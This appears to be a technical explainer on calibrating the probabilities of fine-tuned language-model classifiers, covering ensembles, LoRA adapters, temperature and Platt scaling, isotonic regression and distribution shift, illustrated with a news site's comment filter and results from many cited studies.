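Suppose a single filter's probability for a comment would have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points if the site repeated the whole process, including the collection of training comments, and the correlation between members, ρ, is 0.5. The variance is then 0.04 for one member, 0.024 for five and 0.022 for ten, giving standard deviations of 20, 15.5 and 14.8 points. Adding more members can't bring the standard deviation below 14.1 points. Bias adds to this error, and averaging doesn't change it.

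The first few members therefore bring most of the benefit. Averaging five removes 80% of the seed variance, and averaging ten removes 90%. Rahaman and Thiery's tests on 1,000 training images fit this pattern. One network had a Brier score of 0.464, and ensembles of four, eight and fifteen scored 0.440, 0.435 and 0.432. If you estimate the seed variance from the scores for one and four networks, the formula predicts 0.436 for eight and 0.434 for fifteen. McAfee and Barnes trained ensembles of 100 networks and found that the gains levelled off at about 10 to 20 networks.

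Mattei and Garreau (2023), in *Are Ensembles Getting Better All the Time?*, prove that an ensemble's expected loss keeps falling as it gains members, provided that all members are equally good in expectation and the loss is convex, as log loss and the Brier score are. The error rate is not convex, so the proof does not cover it. If most runs misclassify a comment, a larger ensemble is more likely to misclassify it.

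### Why calibrated members give an underconfident ensemble

In the cases so far, lower confidence was an improvement because the members were overconfident. If the members are already calibrated, averaging makes calibration worse. In Rahaman and Thiery's identity, calibrated members have a score of zero, so the ensemble's score is −2V, which is negative whenever the members' probabilities differ.

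*Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) gives an example in which averaging two calibrated filters produces underconfident probabilities. Suppose each filter gives every comment either a 25% or a 75% probability of being abusive, and the four combinations are equally common. Where both give 75%, every comment is abusive. Where both give 25%, none is, and where they differ, half are. Each filter is calibrated, because three-quarters of the comments it gives 75% are abusive, as are a quarter of those it gives 25%. But when both give 75%, the average is also 75%, even though all of those comments are abusive. The filters have picked up different clues, which together justify more confidence than either does alone, but an average cannot exceed the higher of the two probabilities.

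Statisticians who combine forecasts have long known about this problem. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) cites a 2004 proof by Hora that a weighted average of two different calibrated forecasts of a continuous quantity is never calibrated. Krüger extends the result to a large family of scoring rules that includes the Brier score, and shows that the average becomes more underconfident as the forecasts disagree more.

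Wu and Gales point out that if the members' average confidence equals their average accuracy, an ensemble that is more accurate than that average must be underconfident, because its average confidence cannot exceed theirs. For example, if the members are right 90% of the time with 90% average confidence, and the ensemble is right 92% of the time, the ensemble is underconfident by at least two percentage points. Averaging does preserve a weaker form of calibration. If each member's average probability of abuse equals the share of abusive comments, the ensemble's does too.

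Wu and Gales tested this on CIFAR-100, a collection of images in 100 classes, with three kinds of network. After they had calibrated the members with temperature scaling, the ensemble was underconfident every time. Rahaman and Thiery report figures for the same collection:

| | Accuracy | ECE (points) | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single networks, uncorrected | 70.8% | 9.8 | 1.17 |
| Their average | 78.4% | 5.9 | 0.782 |
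| Single networks, each with its own temperature | 70.8% | 2.1 | 1.07 |
| Their average | 78.4% | 13.2 | 0.859 |

Averaging the overconfident networks improved calibration, but averaging the calibrated ones made the ensemble badly underconfident. Correcting each network first also left the ensemble with a higher log loss than no correction, which is a reason to calibrate after averaging. The underconfidence was large because these networks differed enough for averaging to raise accuracy by almost eight points. Runs that agree more would lose less confidence. Averaging is therefore not a calibration method, because the amount by which it lowers confidence depends on how much the members disagree, not on how overconfident they are.

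## How ensembles of fine-tuned classifiers perform

Averaging the predictions of an ensemble lowers confidence only where its members disagree. When the members are fine-tuned from the same pre-trained weights, the only sources of difference are the new layer's starting weights and the order of the training texts. In tests, averaging such members has nearly always improved calibration but has usually left more than half of the calibration error.

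### RoBERTa with few and many training texts

Kim, Na and colleagues (2023), in *Bag of Tricks for In-Distribution Calibration of Pretrained Transformers*, fine-tuned RoBERTa to classify sentiment (SST-2, two classes), questions (TREC, six types) and discussion posts (20 Newsgroups, 20 topics). They trained for ten epochs on either all the texts for each task or only 10% of them. Their ensembles had two to five members, whichever number gave the best accuracy on validation texts, and the members differed in the starting weights of the new layer. The figures are averages over five runs.

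| Task | Training texts | Accuracy, single → ensemble | ECE (points), single → ensemble | Log loss, single → ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 700 | 91.2% → 91.4% | 7.42 → 4.88 | 0.431 → 0.295 |
| SST-2 | 7,000 | 94.4% → 94.6% | 4.13 → 3.10 | 0.264 → 0.192 |
| TREC | 490 | 94.0% → 95.0% | 4.08 → 2.89 | 0.249 → 0.190 |
| TREC | 4,900 | 97.4% → 97.3% | 2.41 → 2.09 | 0.152 → 0.128 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 910 | 76.6% → 78.1% | 11.37 → 7.51 | 0.904 → 0.790 |
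| 20 Newsgroups | 9,100 | 86.0% → 86.8% | 9.51 → 7.90 | 0.683 → 0.623 |

The ensemble had a lower ECE and log loss in every row, and also when Kim and colleagues repeated the tests with BERT. Averaging reduced RoBERTa's ECE by about a third with 10% of the texts and by 13% to 25% with all of them. The smallest improvement, on TREC, is 0.3 points on a test set of 500 questions, so it could be due to chance.

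Averaging lowered the mean confidence on SST-2 from 98.7% to 96.3% with 700 training texts, but only from 98.5% to 97.7% with 7,000, assuming that nearly all of the ECE was overconfidence. Members trained on more texts agreed more often, so averaging had less effect. Kim and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, because after ten epochs on the same texts, the members have all fitted them in much the same way. In support of this, they found that training methods that limit overfitting kept disagreement higher with similar accuracy. But more data would reduce disagreement even without overfitting, because classifiers that make fewer mistakes have fewer texts to disagree about. The error rate of single classifiers on SST-2 fell from 8.8% with 700 texts to 5.7% with 7,000.

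### Copies agree with each other more than with the labels

In *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) measured how often fine-tuned classifiers disagree on individual texts. They pre-trained BERT in five sizes, with ten seeds per size, and fine-tuned each copy five times per task. On the inference task MNLI, two base-size classifiers with the same pre-training seed but different fine-tuning seeds gave different predictions for 8.5% of the sentence pairs. The figure was 10.6% when the pre-training seeds also differed. Accuracy varied far less, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points.

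These rates mean more when you compare them with the error rate. Suppose a share q of all possible runs would label a certain comment abusive, and suppose these vote shares are calibrated, so that among all comments with this vote share, a share q really are abusive. Two runs picked at random disagree about such a comment with probability

q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q).

Suppose a share q of fine-tuning runs label a comment abusive, and the vote shares are calibrated, so that a fraction q of comments with that share are abusive. Two runs then disagree with probability 2q(1 − q). One run is wrong equally often, with probability q(1 − q) of labelling an acceptable comment abusive plus (1 − q)q of the reverse. *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* (Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2021) proves this equality for any number of classes. In its experiments on image classifiers trained on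 the same data with different seeds, the error rate was typically between 1 and 1.3 times the rate of disagreement.

Zhong and colleagues' base-size classifiers were wrong on about 18.7% of the MNLI pairs, but two fine-tuning runs disagreed on only 8.5%. Because the runs agree too often for how often they are wrong, their vote shares cannot be calibrated, and an ensemble that counts their votes would be overconfident however many runs it had. Varying the pre-training seed as well narrows the gap between the error and disagreement rates but doesn't close it. Pre-training may not be the only reason for the gap, since Jiang and colleagues found that pre-trained image networks often had disagreement rates close to their error rates.

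Jordan uses the same assumption to predict how much a test score should vary between seeds. Whether a comment's true label is abusive or acceptable, the variance of a run's error on it is q(1 − q), which is half the expected error of 2q(1 − q). If errors on different comments are independent, the variance of the error rate on n test comments is

variance ≈ error rate / (2n).

For a filter with a 5% error rate and 1,000 test comments, the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.5 points, so the news site should not give much weight to a one-point difference between two seeds. The formula predicted the variation almost perfectly across 511 two-class tasks that Jordan made by regrouping the ten classes of an image collection.

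Averaging models without checking them first is less reliable for language models whose fine-tuning sometimes goes wrong. Jordan fine-tuned both sizes of BERT 1,000 times on a small paraphrase task. For the smaller BERT, the error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 points between runs, but real differences in quality accounted for only 0.21 points. For the larger BERT, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08. An ensemble of the larger BERT can therefore include models that really are poor, so it makes sense to check each one on validation texts before averaging.

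Zhong and colleagues also split the average error of the base-size classifiers on MNLI, 0.187, into three parts: 0.043 from the fine-tuning seed, 0.010 from the pre-training seed and 0.134 that remains after averaging over both. In terms of squared error, a very large ensemble of fine-tuning runs could remove 23% of the total, and also varying the pre-training seed would remove another 5%. The rest comes from mistakes the runs share. On most sentence pairs, the runs were either all correct or all wrong.

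Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Two-Stage Fine-Tuning for Improved Bias and Variance for Large Pretrained Language Models*, found that models shared an even larger part of their error. They fine-tuned the larger RoBERTa on six language-understanding tasks, using five samples of the training data and five seeds for each sample. The shared error was at least 11 times the variance on every task. Voting among five models still raised the F1 score by 0.4 to 1.9 points on three tasks where single runs were stable, and from 62 to 93 on a small dataset where they were unstable. The measured variance on that dataset was tiny even though the scores were unstable, so the variance estimates may be too low.

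### Different pre-training seeds

New pre-training seeds can matter more on unfamiliar texts. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of these seeds in *Helping or Herding?* using reward models, which are language models fine-tuned to score answers. Developers use the scores to train chatbots or to pick the best of several answers. Reward models typically learn from pairs of answers that people have compared, and the sigmoid of the difference between the two scores is the predicted probability that people prefer the first answer. Training a reward model is therefore much like training a two-class classifier.

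Eisenstein and colleagues pre-trained the language model T5 with five seeds at each of three sizes and fine-tuned each copy five times. The resulting reward models were about equally accurate on held-out comparisons like those in their training data. In one test, the researchers generated many summaries of a forum post with a language model and selected the one that a reward model scored highest. They then used a larger reward model to assess whether that summary was better than an ordinary one from the same language model.

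| Who picks the summary | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| One reward model, on average | 85.3% |
| Five with different fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% |
| Five with different pre-training seeds | 90.0% |

Varying the pre-training seed more than doubled the gain here, but in Zhong and colleagues' data it added much less than varying the fine-tuning seed. The likely reason is that Zhong and colleagues used test texts from the same source as the training texts, while the summaries here were selected for their high scores. Selecting the highest-scoring of many summaries tends to favor those the reward model overrates. Eisenstein and colleagues found that other reward models with the same pre-training seed overrated these summaries too, while those with a different pre-training seed gave them considerably lower scores. Users who reword an abusive comment until it passes the news site's filter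 select texts in a similar way, so the site may gain more from using different pre-trained models than tests on ordinary comments would suggest.

Some errors appeared in every ensemble member, whatever the seed. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a chatbot to score well with an ensemble of five models pre-trained with different seeds, about half of its answers became lists. In the human comparisons, about 8% of answers were lists, and lists were equally common among preferred and rejected answers. In a similar experiment, summaries doubled in length. All the members scored these outputs highly, so disagreement between them could not be used to detect the errors. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that all members can extrapolate in the same wrong direction when outputs are far from the training data.

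### LoRA ensembles

Storing several copies of a large language model takes a lot of space, but the members of a LoRA ensemble can share the frozen original weights. Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph (2023), in *LoRA ensembles for large language model fine-tuning*, used LLaMA-13b, which has 13 billion weights and takes 25 gigabytes. Each set of added matrices, called an adapter, takes only 30 megabytes and loads in a tenth of a second.

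Ensembles of five adapters usually improved both accuracy and calibration on six sets of multiple-choice questions, but the remaining overconfidence varied greatly. On a set with 8,741 training questions about everyday knowledge, the ensemble was right 83% of the time and had an ECE of 6 points. On a set of science and mathematics questions, with only 411 for training, it was right 41% of the time and had an ECE of 40 points. Its log loss there was 4.04, whereas giving each of the four answers a probability of 25% would result in 1.39. Averaging did not stop the log loss from rising sharply during the 20 epochs of training, but a very strong penalty on large weights did.

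The adapters differed in their random starting weights and in the order of the training questions. An experiment that varied one at a time found that either was enough to make an ensemble useful, though the order of the questions contributed more. Ensembles made by training only the last layer several times worked badly, and one was right on only 52% of the everyday-knowledge questions. *UMM-RM*, a 2025 paper on reward models, cites a similar result, in which LoRA ensembles protected better against misleadingly high scores than ensembles of linear output layers did.

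Results are broadly similar for newer language models. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, compared a single adapter with a LoRA ensemble on the eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. Across six reasoning tasks, the ensemble lowered the average ECE from 12.1 points to 10.2 and the average log loss from 0.73 to 0.56. It reduced ECE by at most a fifth on any one task.

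The ensemble helped more when the questions were unfamiliar. Zhang and colleagues trained adapters on elementary science questions, and combining them reduced the ECE from 38.4 points to 26.8 on college physics and from 32.5 to 18.9 on college chemistry. Greater disagreement between the adapters on unfamiliar questions would explain the larger improvement. The ensemble still did poorly on physics, where its log loss of 1.50 was worse than the loss from giving all four answers the same probability.

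### Averaging over prompts and prompted models

A developer can also get several predictions from a generative model, without further training, by rewording the question. In *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), which covers models that control robots, calibration error generally fell as predictions were averaged over more versions of an instruction. Three methods of rewording the instruction all gave lower error than the original alone.

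Correcting a single prompt's probabilities can improve calibration more than averaging over prompts. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026) cites a study of a prompt-averaging method called CAPE, in which some individual prompts with a fitted temperature had a lower ECE than an uncorrected average over prompts. Averaging never gives a higher log loss than the members have on average, so outperforming a typical prompt is an easy test. *Calibrating MLLM-as-a-judge via Multimodal Bayesian Prompt Ensembles* (2025) uses a harder one, with baselines that include the single prompt with the best accuracy on validation examples.

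Another option is to average the predictions of different models. The writing-software company Superhuman did this to create training labels for classifiers that recognize, for example, what type of document a user is writing. Frazer's *Soft Labels, Hard Wins* explains that the company prompted several GPT and Gemini models, which it had not fine-tuned for the task, and averaged their probabilities. About 99% of the models' raw predictions were above 95% or below 5%.

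The averaged probabilities clustered around 100% when all six models agreed, 83% when one disagreed and 66% when two did. Because each model was nearly certain, these averages were about the same as vote shares. To find out whether 83% is correct, the company would have to check how often the majority is right when one model disagrees.

Superhuman found little disagreement among its strongest models, so it added a weaker one to the ensemble. A weaker model can help because it gets some examples right that stronger models get wrong. In Zhong and colleagues' tests, the largest BERT was about ten points more accurate on MNLI than the smallest, yet it did worse on at least 4% of the sentence pairs. But a weak model also disagrees with strong ones when they are right, so adding one can lower confidence in correct predictions. Superhuman then made the averaged probabilities even less extreme, especially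 for short texts. Classifiers trained on the resulting probabilities separated the classes 10% better, on a standard measure of ranking quality, than classifiers trained on plain labels. The probabilities were therefore useful for training, but this result does not show whether they were calibrated.

### What the extra diversity costs

An ensemble of separately fine-tuned models multiplies the compute needed for training and prediction by the number of members. Kim and colleagues compared it with two less compute-intensive ways of getting several predictions from one trained model. Monte Carlo dropout switches off random parts of the model for each prediction. MIMO (multi-input, multi-output) gives the model several versions of its first and last attention layers, which share everything in between. The times are for two members or two predictions on SST-2, while the ECE figures come from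 the main tests, which could use more than two.

| Method | ECE with 700 training texts | ECE with 7,000 training texts | Training time | Prediction time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single RoBERTa | 7.42 | 4.13 | 1,032 s | 8.2 s |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 6.84 | 3.64 | 1,032 s | 15.6 s |
| MIMO | 6.21 | 2.68 | 1,178 s | 9.1 s |
| Separate models | 4.88 | 3.10 | 2,061 s | 15.6 s |

On SST-2, separate models were clearly the best with few training texts. With the full set, MIMO had a lower ECE than separate models and took only about a tenth longer to predict than a single model. On 20 Newsgroups, MIMO did better with few texts and separate models with many. Monte Carlo dropout was the weakest of the three in most of these comparisons. Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph also found that dropout barely improved on a single adapter, although Xiao and colleagues had found that it lowered ECE more than an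 ensemble of five.

With LoRA, an ensemble needs much less storage, but each adapter still needs its own training run and its own pass through the model for every text. Spreading the members over several datasets can reduce the computation needed for training. *Efficient Ensemble for Fine-tuning Language Models on Multiple Datasets* (2025) reports 10% higher accuracy than ordinary fine-tuning with 8% more computation, though higher accuracy does not guarantee better calibration.

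Zhang and colleagues train a single adapter whose components switch on and off at random, with probabilities learned in training, and average ten of its predictions. Their method had an average ECE of 4.1 points on the six tasks where the LoRA ensemble had 10.2. Training took 28% to 40% less time than for an ordinary adapter, but prediction took six to eight times as long. Much of the improvement probably comes from the training rather than the averaging, since the method remained competitive when they used one prediction instead of ten.

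New pre-training seeds are the most expensive source of diversity, because pre-training costs far more than fine-tuning. Zhong and colleagues published their copies of BERT, and Eisenstein and colleagues published their copies of T5, so a developer using these older models can download several copies and pay only for fine-tuning. Developers rarely have such copies of a current large model, so they would have to combine models from different families, as Superhuman did.

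## Correcting probabilities after training

Post-hoc calibration takes very little computation compared with training and running an ensemble. The developer keeps the trained classifier, adds a formula that turns its outputs into new probabilities, and fits the formula to held-out texts. The most common formula has a single adjustable number, which is often enough to remove most of the overconfidence if new texts resemble the held-out ones.

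### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same number T, the temperature, before computing the probabilities. With two classes this gives

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T)),

and with more classes the softmax function takes z_k/T in place of z_k. A temperature above 1 lowers confidence, a temperature below 1 raises it, and a temperature of 1 changes nothing. If the comment filter gives a logit of 8 and the temperature is 2.7, the new logit is 2.96, and the probability falls from 99.97% to 95.1%.

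| Logit | Original probability | With a temperature of 2.7 | With a temperature of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 59.2% | 52.8% |
| 3 | 95.3% | 75.2% | 58.3% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 86.4% | 63.5% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 95.1% | 70.9% |

To fit the temperature, the developer runs the finished classifier on held-out texts, stores the logits and searches for the T that gives the lowest log loss. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that this search is easy, because the loss is a convex function of 1/T and has exactly one minimum if the classifier gets at least one held-out text wrong. At that minimum, the average log loss equals the average entropy of the corrected probabilities, which is the loss you would expect if those probabilities were right. For a filter that is right 95% of the time and always gives logits of 8 or −8, the best temperature is 8/2.94, or about 2.7.

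Fitting the temperature fails if the classifier makes no mistakes on the held-out texts. The loss then keeps falling as the temperature approaches zero, so the correction pushes every probability toward 0% or 100%. A classifier can easily make no mistakes on a small sample. For example, a filter with 98% accuracy has a 36% chance of classifying all 50 held-out comments correctly. Mattei and Loureiro suggest forbidding temperatures below 1, so that the corrected classifier can never be more confident than the original.

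Temperature scaling also works without the logits. If you raise each class probability to the power 1/T and rescale the results to add up to 1, you get the same answer. But you need the probabilities to enough decimal places. If a service rounds both 99.97% and 99.9999% to 100%, the rounding loses the difference between a logit of 8 and one of 14, and no temperature can bring either probability below 100%.

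### Slopes, shifts and steps

Platt scaling, for two classes, fits a slope a and a shift b:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(az + b))).

Temperature scaling is the special case where a is 1/T and b is zero. The shift b raises or lowers all logits by the same amount, which helps if a filter calls too many comments abusive overall. It also moves the point at which the decision changes. With a slope of 0.37 and a shift of −0.5, a comment with a logit of 1 goes from 73% to 47%, so the filter classes it as acceptable. Mattei and Loureiro show that temperature scaling is the only such linear correction that never changes a decision.

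With more classes there are several ways to add slopes and shifts. The table gives the number of values to fit for a task with 77 classes.

| Correction | New logit for class k | Values to fit |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | z_k / T | 1 |
| One slope, a shift for each class | a z_k + b_k | 78 |
| Vector scaling | a_k z_k + b_k | 154 |
| Matrix scaling | a weighted sum of all 77 logits, plus b_k | 6,006 |

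A correction with more parameters can fix more kinds of error, but it can also fit chance patterns in the held-out sample. Rahaman and Thiery found that, with 50 to 500 held-out images, vector and matrix scaling overfitted and had no significant advantage over a single temperature. According to Mattei and Loureiro, later studies found that matrix scaling can be competitive if the developer carefully penalizes large adjustments.

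Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower probability. You sort the held-out comments by score and start with 100% for each abusive comment and 0% for each acceptable one. Wherever a value is higher than the one after it, you merge the two by replacing both with their average, and you continue merging until the values never fall. Suppose five comments, from lowest score to highest, are acceptable, abusive, acceptable, abusive and abusive. The second value is higher than the third, so you merge them, and the five probabilities become 0%, 50%, 50%, 100% and 100%.

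Isotonic regression fits a step function whose number of steps depends on the data, so it can correct miscalibration that adjusting a slope and shift can't. But each step needs enough comments of its own. The highest step is a particular problem for a filter with extreme scores. If 97% of the highest-scoring comments are abusive, a run of 20 of them will all be abusive 54% of the time, and isotonic regression will then give all such comments a probability of 100%. If even one comment given 100% is acceptable, the log loss is infinite. Comments on the same step also get the same probability, so their order is lost.

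### What a temperature leaves unchanged

Suppose a direct threat and a sarcastic joke both get a logit of 8. Raters would agree about the threat and might split evenly over the joke, but a temperature of 2.7 gives both 95.1%. Any correction that uses only the logit must give them the same probability. With two classes, a temperature also keeps all comments in the same order and moves none across 50%. If the news site sends reviewers the comments closest to 50%, they will see the same comments as before.

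With fixed limits, however, scaling with a temperature of 2.7 widens the site's review band from original logits between −2.94 and 2.94 to those between −7.95 and 7.95, so reviewers may get far more comments. The site could have produced the same queue by keeping the old probabilities and moving its limits to 0.035% and 99.965%, but it would still have needed the held-out labels to know to choose those limits.

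With three or more classes, a temperature can change which of two texts has the higher confidence. Suppose a classifier gives one text probabilities of 60%, 40% and 0%, and another 62%, 19% and 19%. A temperature of 2 lowers the first text's confidence to 55% and the second's to 47%, so their order reverses, although each text keeps its predicted class.

Some methods compute a separate temperature for each text to avoid the limits of a single one. Estienne and colleagues tested a version that derives the temperature from the language model's internal representation of the text. On fine-tuned models, this version did no better than using one temperature for all texts, and sometimes did worse.

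### Temperatures for content moderators

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) measured how much temperature scaling improves the calibration of language models when they moderate content. The test set has about 1,400 texts from seven public safety benchmarks, and roughly half are harmful. Hu asked six general-purpose models, none fine-tuned for moderation, whether to flag each text, and computed their confidence from the probabilities of the two answer tokens. Hu then fitted one temperature per model on half of the texts and measured the ECE on the other half, repeating this with 20 random splits.

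| Model | Fitted temperature | ECE before (points) | ECE after (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 2.7 | 12.5 | 4.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 5.7 | 19.8 | 3.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 5.9 | 12.5 | 3.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.2 | 16.9 | 3.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.1 | 19.4 | 5.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.0 | 36.8 | 11.8 |

All six models were overconfident, and a single temperature reduced their ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 without changing their decisions. Llama flagged 85% of the harmless texts before scaling, and afterwards it flagged the same texts with less confidence. Its remaining ECE of 11.8 points is the highest of the six. Shifting its scores would suit this model better, since nearly all its errors are false positives.

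Calibration is also a poor guide to how useful a model's confidence is for choosing which texts to review. After scaling, Gemma and OLMo had similar ECEs, of 3.7 and 4.8 points. But if human reviewers take the half of the texts on which each model is least confident, Gemma misclassifies 8.4% of the rest and OLMo 24.7%. Scaling doesn't change these error rates, because it leaves the texts in the same order of confidence.

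Hu also asked the models to state their confidence on a scale from 1 to 10. Without any correction, the stated confidence was better calibrated than the token probabilities for every model. After Hu fitted a temperature, the token probabilities had the lower ECE for five of the six models. They also separated right decisions from wrong ones better for all six. A developer with some labelled texts is therefore better off correcting the token probabilities than asking the model to state its confidence.

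### Correcting a classifier fine-tuned with LoRA

The most thorough test on fine-tuned language models comes from Estienne and colleagues, who used LoRA to fine-tune two generative models, Llama 3.2 with one billion weights and Qwen2.5 with seven billion. The five tasks were classifying film reviews (SST-2, 2 classes), news articles (AG News, 4), encyclopedia articles (DBPedia, 14), discussion posts (20 Newsgroups, 20) and bank customers' requests (Banking77, 77). They used between 32 and 2,464 labelled texts, to imitate a developer with little labelled data.

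Estienne and colleagues trained a model on all of the few available texts, fitted the temperature on the same texts, and got exactly the same results as with no correction. Fine-tuning had already minimized the log loss on those texts, so the model was calibrated on them and the best temperature was 1. The model is overconfident only on texts it has not seen. Permanently setting some texts aside to fit the temperature solves this problem but leaves fewer for training, which makes the decisions worse.

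Their procedure uses every text for both purposes:

1. Fine-tune the model on 70% of the labelled texts until the training loss stops falling.
2. Fit the temperature on the other 30%, using this model's predictions.
3. Fine-tune the original model again, this time on all the labelled texts.
4. Apply the temperature from step 2 to the predictions of the model from step 3.

The temperature comes from one model and corrects another, so the procedure relies on both models being overconfident to a similar degree. The table gives the results for Llama as normalised cross-entropy, where 1 means the probabilities are no better than the base rates. Each figure is the median over five or nine random choices of training texts.

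| Task | Labelled texts | LoRA alone | LoRA with early stopping | LoRA with temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 32 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| SST-2 | 512 | 0.68 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| AG News | 32 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| AG News | 512 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| DBPedia | 56 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| DBPedia | 896 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 80 | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 1,280 | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
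| Banking77 | 154 | 1.05 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Banking77 | 2,464 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.11 |

The temperature cut the loss by about half on SST-2 with 512 texts and on Banking77 with 154. On DBPedia, where the model made very few mistakes, there was nothing to gain. After correction, miscalibration accounted for less than a fifth of the remaining log loss on every task.

For early stopping, the researchers used the held-out 30% to find the number of training steps with the lowest loss, then trained on all the texts for that many steps. This also reduced overconfidence, but it made the decisions less accurate. On AG News with 512 texts, the error rate was about 12% with early stopping and 10% without. Using a temperature instead gave a lower log loss and kept the lower error rate. Early stopping's Brier score was no better than plain LoRA's, which suggests that its main benefit was to avoid giving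 true classes extremely low probabilities.

Label smoothing, which penalizes the model during training for probabilities far from an even spread, also improved the log loss. But the best penalty strength varied with the task and the number of texts, and finding it takes a separate training run for each candidate strength, whereas fitting a temperature takes only one extra run. Adding a temperature to a model trained with early stopping or label smoothing worked no better than adding it to plain LoRA.

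A shift for each class made a large difference only before fine-tuning. When Estienne and colleagues corrected the prompted models, a temperature alone did much worse than a slope with shifts. A prompted model may favor some label names regardless of the text, and a temperature cannot remove that preference. Correcting a prompted model takes little computation, and with few texts it could even beat fine-tuning. On Banking77 with 154 texts, the prompted Llama with a slope and shifts scored 0.60, while the uncorrected fine-tuned one scored 1.05 (lower is better). During fine-tuning, the model learns how common each class is, so the main remaining error is overconfidence. On the fine-tuned models, a temperature alone was consistently the best correction, and adding shifts only made overfitting more likely.

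The results for Qwen were similar overall, with one exception. On SST-2 with 32 texts, the temperature raised the normalised cross-entropy from 0.45 to 0.53. Only about ten texts were left for fitting the temperature, and with an error rate between 5% and 6% on this task, Qwen would classify all ten correctly more than half the time. The likely cause is therefore the failure that Mattei and Loureiro describe, in which the fit raises confidence because the classifier makes no mistakes on the texts used for fitting. With 512 texts, the temperature halved Qwen's normalised cross-entropy on the same task, from 0.40 to 0.20.

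### Before or after averaging

A developer with an ensemble has to decide where the temperature goes. The first option is to calibrate each member separately and then average:

p = (1/M) Σ_m softmax(z_m / T_m).

Another is to divide all members' logits by one shared temperature, chosen to give the averaged probabilities the lowest log loss:

p = (1/M) Σ_m softmax(z_m / T).

Or the developer can average the uncorrected probabilities and rescale the result:

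p = softmax(ln p̄ / T), where p̄ is the average.

Calibrating each ensemble member separately is the worst of the three options, because averaging the calibrated members' predictions produces underconfident probabilities. The table compares the options on two tasks. The image figures come from Rahaman and Thiery's test with 100 classes. The text figures come from *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (Fredsgaard and Schmidt, 2025), which sorted AG News articles into four topics using eight networks of an older kind, trained from scratch rather than fine-tuned from a language model.

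| | Images: ECE (points) | Images: log loss | News: ECE (points) | News: log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average, no correction | 5.9 | 0.782 | 2.1 | 0.235 |
| Each member calibrated, then averaged | 13.2 | 0.859 | 4.2 | 0.242 |
| One shared temperature | not given | not given | 2.1 | 0.234 |
| Averaged, then calibrated | 3.4 | 0.770 | not given | not given |

On the news articles, separate temperatures cut the average ECE of the single networks from 3.8 points to 1.6 but doubled the ensemble's. The shared temperature left the single networks overconfident, at 3.5 points, and averaging then removed the excess confidence. Fredsgaard and Schmidt's figures show no clear improvement from the shared temperature on this task, whatever the share of texts held out, because the uncorrected ensemble was already well calibrated. They nevertheless count the task among those that a shared temperature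 improved.

Both studies found that a shared temperature and a temperature fitted after averaging perform almost equally well. Calibrating after averaging is simpler and never changes the ensemble's decision, whereas a shared temperature can change it. For example, if three filters give a comment logits of 3, 3 and −8, their average probability of abuse is 64%, but a shared temperature of 4 lowers it to 49%.

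The best temperature for an ensemble can be below 1, as it was in all of Rahaman and Thiery's experiments, where the averaged predictions were underconfident. But the average of classifiers fine-tuned from the same language model is usually still overconfident and needs a temperature above 1. Fitting the temperature on held-out texts after averaging handles both cases, because the fitted value can be above or below 1.

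The held-out texts must be new to every member, so holding out more of them leaves less training data. On the news task, Fredsgaard and Schmidt found that the ensemble's error rate was 7.5% with 5% of the texts held out and 7.9% with 20%. But when they fitted a shared temperature for an image ensemble on only 50 images, the log loss averaged 0.54 over ten runs, compared with 0.13 without correction. An ensemble with a 4% error rate has a 13% chance of classifying all 50 images correctly, so this should happen in about one run out of ten, and one such run is enough to raise the average loss sharply. Holding out between 1% and 5% usually worked best, which is 1,200 to 6,000 articles for the news task.

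They also tried a compromise for developers with little data. Each member has its own held-out set and shares half of it with each of two neighbours, so every text helps to train most of the members. No text is new to the whole ensemble, but the developer can fit the temperature on pairs of members that share held-out texts. On the news task with 5% held out, this gave an ECE of 2.8 points, compared with 2.1 for a common held-out set. The error is probably higher because averaging eight networks lowers confidence more than averaging two, so a temperature that suits a pair is too high for all eight.

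An ensemble might not need temperature scaling if its training stops at the right moment. Fredsgaard and Schmidt stopped training all members together once the loss of the members' averaged prediction no longer improved, and found that temperature scaling afterwards brought no consistent benefit.

### When the texts change

In all the text results above, the researchers fitted and tested the correction on texts from the same source. On a news site, new comments can differ from those used to fit the correction, because readers argue about new subjects, abuse becomes more or less common, and different people start to comment. Each of these changes can make a good correction inaccurate, and the remedy depends on what has changed.

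A temperature fitted before a change of topic can leave a classifier overconfident afterwards. Suppose a site's comment filter gives logits of 8 or −8 and is right 95% of the time. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 2.7 corrects its confidence to 95%. Then an election begins, the comments fill with unfamiliar names and slang, and accuracy falls to 85%. If the logits stay as large, the corrected confidence is still 95%, ten points too high, and the right temperature would be 4.6. In Desai and Durrett's tests, BERT's best temperature was more than twice as high for tweets as for Quora questions, so a temperature fitted on the questions would have left it overconfident on the tweets.

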